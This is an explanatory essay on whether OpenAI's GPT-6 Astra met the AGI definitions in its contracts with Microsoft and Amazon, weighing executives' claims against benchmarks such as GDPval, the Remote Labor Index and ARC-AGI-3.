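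The Information based its report about an AGI milestone on anonymous sources and published it two days before the companies signed, while they were still negotiating the terms. The Financial Times later described the condition more loosely as a major breakthrough in AI technology. Amazon wrote in its press release that it expected to invest the $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". That timing fits a public offering better than AGI, unless the milestone was much easier to reach than the definition in Microsoft's contract.

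The AGI condition in the Amazon deal is plausible but unconfirmed. On the day of the announcement, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But he ruled out only deals that stop at AGI. An AGI milestone that required Amazon to pay would not stop the deal, so his statement could be true even if The Information was right.

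The unredacted parts show that OpenAI would have acted first, as under Microsoft's contract. It had to notify Amazon in writing within two business days of the event, and Amazon then had five business days to buy the shares. The visible text does not mention an expert panel or any other outside party to decide whether the event had happened, though a redacted passage could. If Amazon had disputed OpenAI's notice, the case would have gone to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where a judge would have decided it without a jury.

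Amazon would have had less reason than Microsoft to fight a declaration, because the letter fixed the price in advance at roughly $688 a share. If OpenAI had really built AGI and its shares had doubled in value, Amazon would have paid $35 billion for shares worth $70 billion. It would have wanted to refuse only if it thought the shares were worth less than the agreed price, most likely because it did not believe OpenAI's claim. Microsoft, by contrast, stood to lose the most money under its contract if the declaration was true.

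The trigger was never used. Amazon bought $13.7 billion of the shares in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion soon afterward, according to a Chinese news brief, 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had neither gone public nor met the milestone. Amazon's commitment ended once it had paid in full, so no money now depends on the redacted definition.

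## Had the contract's definition of AGI been met by late 2026?

On 3 September 2026, about four months after Microsoft and OpenAI made their payments independent of technical progress, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. When reporters asked about AGI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). The following Monday, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" in a post quoted by Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

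Astra probably did not meet the 2019 contract's definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". In the test that most resembles paid work, it matched professionals on about one project in five. But there is a serious case that it did meet the definition, because earlier models had already matched or beaten experts on almost three quarters of the tasks in another test, which OpenAI designed.

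### What Brockman said, and what OpenAI did not

Brockman was more tentative than the headlines suggested. He told reporters that people might one day date the arrival of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model". Fortune (2026) reported that he had once expected AGI to arrive all at once, but now thought it had come piece by piece. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that he said he would leave it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified.

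Brockman gave a longer account before the launch in the business newsletter Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said "we're into the AGI era now" but did not commit to which model crossed "most people's AGI threshold". It might have been the previous model or Astra, or it might be the next one. He called the definition "blurry" and said OpenAI's founders had expected AGI to arrive at a single point in time that everyone would recognize.

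None of this was a formal declaration of AGI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was making one, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Press coverage of the launch mentions no vote or statement by OpenAI's board. Shortly before the launch, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but also suggested it was "sort of" here.

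By the end of November the two men were promoting a different measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. Their proposal for shared limits on superintelligence would rely on it, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Unlike the contract's definition, perplexity can be computed in an afternoon, but it has no direct connection to paid work.

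Brockman and Huang both had something to gain. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nvidia is one of its main partners. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Brockman and Huang could still be right, but their interests are a reason to look for better evidence than their word.

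### Taking the definition apart

"Highly autonomous" is the easiest part of the definition for Astra to meet. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Brockman gave Stratechery an example of how far OpenAI already trusted its models. A month before a deadline for its Jalapeño chip, engineers let a model keep optimizing the design without reading its changes, because they could verify automatically that the results were correct. When they later read the changes, they found optimizations that were on their own list but that they would never have had time to make.

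Microsoft could have objected that OpenAI's models are not autonomous because OpenAI keeps them under human control. In the same interview, Brockman said that human oversight must last forever, and OpenAI trained Astra to stay within what the user intended. But the definition more plausibly requires a system that can finish work without help than one that nobody supervises. An accountant, for example, works autonomously and still answers to a boss.

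"Outperforms humans" is harder, because the public parts of the contract don't specify which humans. A system might draft a lease better than most adults but worse than most property lawyers. For paid work, it makes sense to compare the system with people who normally do the job. "Outperforms" also seems to exclude a tie, unless price and speed count. An employer who gets equally good work overnight for a tenth of the price would probably say the machine had outperformed the employee.

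"Most" presumably means more than half, but the 2019 sentence does not specify half of what. Fortune paraphrased OpenAI's old definition as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people, which is a much stricter test of how much work the system must be able to do.

The last phrase, "economically valuable work", does not exclude manual work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the phrase contains a value judgement, since what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If pay is the measure, a nursing assistant's hour counts for less than a banker's, and an hour spent caring for one's own parent may not count at all.

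A small example shows how much these choices matter. Imagine an economy with three kinds of work and a system with the following abilities:

| Kind of work | Share of hours | Share of wages | Share the system does better than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-paid computer work | 20% | 45% | 85% |
| Other computer work | 30% | 25% | 60% |
| Physical and face-to-face work | 50% | 30% | 0% |

Is it AGI?

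| How the definition is read | Result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| All work, weighted by wages | 53% | Yes |
| All work, weighted by hours | 35% | No |
| Computer work only, weighted by hours | 70% | Yes |
| Whole jobs, counting a job only if the system does at least 90% of it better | 0% | No |

The last row assumes that every job resembles the average for its group. In that case, the system is better than people at most of what a programmer or clerk does, but no employer can give it a whole job. The word "work" fits a count of tasks somewhat better than a count of jobs. Still, someone who had heard only that AGI had arrived would be surprised that every job still existed.

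### GDPval

OpenAI built a test for the kind of question the contract's definition raises. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own jobs, and experts compared the models' work with the professionals'. In updated results, the best model won or tied about 74 percent of these comparisons.

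A GDPval score is the obvious number to cite for a claim about economically valuable work. But OpenAI left GDPval out of Astra's launch materials, as TechRepublic pointed out, and relied on a collection of more specialized tests. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason, such as thinking the benchmark had become too easy to be interesting. Still, without a score, there is no direct comparison between Astra and human professionals on OpenAI's own test of paid work.

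Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran its own adaptation of GDPval on Astra and scored it with Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons. Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that graders would be expected to prefer the older model's work about 56 percent of the time. Astra may have scored lower because it did less work, taking 24 turns per task against 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same firm's test of multi-week office projects, Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by about 90 points.

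Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first in the newest ratings, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, with 1866 points, just ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These ratings compare models with one another, so they do not show whether any of them outperforms people.

GDPval also covers only part of each occupation. It includes concierges, social workers and police supervisors, but tests only the work they produce on a computer. A model can write a good case report for a social worker without being able to visit the family. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) add that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. They conclude that even high scores would not imply that AI could take over digital professions from end to end. GDPval gives the model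 a task that someone has already defined, whereas much of a professional's value lies in working out what the task is.

### The Remote Labor Index

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses 240 projects that clients had paid for, collected from freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork. They include building plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and about $633.

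The AI system gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| When | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the benchmark's launch | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
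| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% |

Astra scored 20.83 percent in Scale Labs' October ranking. It succeeded on 50 of 240 projects, one fewer than Opus 5.5. The margin of error for a sample this size is about 5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain why the score is so far below 50 percent. The scores are also generous by the contract's standard, because a tie counts as a success.

The Center for AI Safety developed the index with Scale Labs, and its *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows how the models fail. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone. Fable 5's design looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. Another client wanted a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, and a malformed 3D model that did not match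 the picture.

To give the models a fair chance in the July tests, the researchers allowed them up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent to criticize the work before delivery. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, one acceptable result could therefore cost as much as $950, which is more than the average freelancer charged. The true figure may be well below that, since $150 was a ceiling. Someone would also have to check which results were acceptable. If "outperforms" takes account of cost, a low success rate counts against the models both directly and by raising the cost of each acceptable result.

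The index also covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes physical labor, projects whose results take a long time to judge, and anything that requires talking to the client. It weights all projects equally, so a $50 logo counts as much as a $5,000 building design. Scale Labs' second measure, the dollar value of the projects a model completes, would be closer to the contract's wording.

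### One model, two scores

Brockman drew attention to a different result, Astra's score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. But AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a comparison by a group of AGI researchers, lists two scores for Astra on this test. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, measured 62.7 percent with the standard software it uses for every company's models. Astra reached 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

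TechRepublic gives the average human tester's score as 48 percent, so Astra beat that average either way. For other models, the setup can determine whether they beat it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 percent without elaborate memory and tools, and 100 percent when Nvidia added them.

The contract refers to a "system", which favors counting the memory and tools if they are part of what OpenAI built. People also rely on memory when they do a job. But a benchmark score describes a particular combination of model and software, and the two companies could have argued over which combination to test. The same problem affects tests of office work. OpenAI reported that Astra completed 41.4 percent of AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, while Artificial Analysis measured 69 percent with its own version.

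ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about whether the contract's definition was met, because its games are not work that people are paid to do. ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The AGI Society found that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI and that nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the abilities they had proposed. It lists proposed tests ranging from Turing's imitation game to ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, of which a system would have to complete eight. One of the older proposals, the Nilsson Employment Test, is much closer to the contract's definition because it tests whether machines could do the jobs that people are paid for.

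### The case that AGI had arrived

An advocate for OpenAI would start with the 74 percent result on GDPval, and models have improved since then. Astra tied for first place in Artificial Analysis' overall index, led its test of business workflows, and could operate ordinary software directly, often at what Brockman called superhuman speed.

The Remote Labor Index is weaker evidence that the definition had not been met than it first appears, because it gives a lot of weight to 3D models, animation and graphic design, where AI systems are unusually weak and small visual flaws ruin a project. Far more people work in administration, sales and accounting than in jewelry design. The index also gives no credit for partial success. A model that does 90 percent of an architect's work in ten minutes scores zero if the last 10 percent is wrong, even though it would make a very large difference to the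 architect.

The contract requires superior performance at *most* paid work, so a machine can meet the definition without resembling a person. Walsh said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities and would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but few people are paid to do what eight-year-olds do, so such gaps don't matter here. Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback program at Anthropic, said the remaining difference is in experience rather than ability, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The definition does not mention experience.

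Finally, OpenAI had an internal model more capable than Astra. The AGI Society reports that this model produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra then formalized and verified it. Since an unreleased system could count as AGI, the internal model may have qualified even if Astra fell just short.

### The case that it had not

Much economically valuable work is physical, such as lifting, driving, cooking, nursing and repairing things, but none of the tests behind the September claims measured it. In November, Artificial Analysis began testing whether language models could control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks.

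Even GDPval's 74 percent, which counts ties as well as wins, does not automatically mean that a system outperforms people at "most" of all work. If AI beats people at 74 percent of computer work and at no physical work, computer work has to make up at least 68 percent of the total value of work for the system to meet the definition.

The Remote Labor Index is worse for OpenAI. Astra's score of 21 percent would not meet the definition even if all work were done on computers. The index may lean toward difficult visual projects, but it leaves out client contact, which models would also have to handle in most jobs. Task length does not explain the failures either, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took humans longer. Models could take minutes to finish digital art or coding that takes a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest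 a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

Clients also behaved as if they still needed human workers. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. This is weak evidence about what the models could do, because businesses are slow to change. But clients would be unlikely to pay for more hours of human work on AI-related projects if AI were already better than people at most of that work.

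The case against is stronger. Concluding that Astra met the definition requires leaving out physical work, or assuming that it is worth less than a third of the total, and also accepting that tidy, self-contained tasks represent whole occupations. These assumptions are defensible for some purposes, but neither is in the definition that the companies signed. The rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5 percent to 21 percent suggests that the argument about computer work may soon become less lopsided.

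### Astra under each version of the clause

The answer would have had very different consequences depending on which agreement was in force when Astra came out.

| Version | Who would have decided | On what evidence | What a finding of AGI would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Whatever the board considered | Excluded Astra from Microsoft's licence |
| 2023, "sufficient AGI" | OpenAI, with Microsoft's agreement | A forecast of about $100 billion in profit | Reportedly ended Microsoft's access |
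| October 2025 | OpenAI, then the expert panel | Never disclosed | Ended the revenue share, exclusivity and research rights |
| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as the payments are concerned | None | Nothing for the payments; possibly ended research rights |

Under the 2019 contract, the board decided whether AGI had been reached, so Brockman's opinion would not have been enough. If the directors had voted on 3 September, they could have cited Astra's test results and the 74 percent that earlier models achieved on GDPval. Microsoft would have asked why they had no GDPval score for Astra and would have cited the Remote Labor Index in response. The result would have depended on how much discretion the contract gave the board.

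Microsoft would have lost its rights to Astra. Brockman's remark that "maybe it was the previous model" would also have alarmed the company, because if the licence depended on capability, a board that agreed with him could have taken away GPT-5.6 Sol as well. But Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted "spiritual concept" in court to contest the decision. Brockman would surely have chosen his words more carefully if that contract had still been in force.

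**Sufficient AGI.** OpenAI would have had to persuade Microsoft that Astra could generate about $100 billion in total profit, or more if the threshold had risen along with the investors' targets. Its best evidence would have been its valuation of more than $852 billion, reported by Information Age. Investors would have been unlikely to value OpenAI so highly unless they expected its profits to eventually far exceed $100 billion.

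But that value included every model OpenAI might ever build, while the test concerned what a system could earn. If Astra brought in $50 billion a year and OpenAI kept a fifth of it as profit, reaching $100 billion would take ten years. Few models stay competitive for even two years, which would yield $20 billion at that rate, and by October Opus 5.5 had already slightly outscored Astra on the Remote Labor Index. The assumed margin is also generous for a company that had not expected to make an annual profit before 2029. Microsoft could reasonably have refused, unless "system" meant Astra and all its successors.

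The expert panel could not have acted on a remark at a press briefing, because OpenAI had to declare AGI first. If OpenAI had declared it, the panel would probably have rejected the claim, because the definition has no exception for physical work and Astra's score on paid remote projects was very low. A panel that considered only computer work and trusted tests like GDPval might have accepted the claim.

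The panel would have had trouble speeding up its decision by having AI grade the results. When the Center for AI Safety tried this on the Remote Labor Index, its automated judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. The decision would also have depended on who was on the panel. Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, told the Harvard panel that he was "p-zero" on AGI, meaning he saw no chance of it ever arriving. He was speaking for himself, but a panel of people who shared his view would have rejected any system, while a panel of people who agreed with Brockman might have accepted the previous one.

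If the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2026, OpenAI would have saved about $40 billion in revenue share payments, assuming revenue of $50 billion a year. Microsoft could still have used Astra.

The April 2026 terms were the ones in force, so Astra's arrival changed no payments. OpenAI announced that Astra would go on sale within days through its own API, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock. Microsoft and Amazon, its largest competitor in cloud computing, therefore both got the model that Brockman considered AGI.
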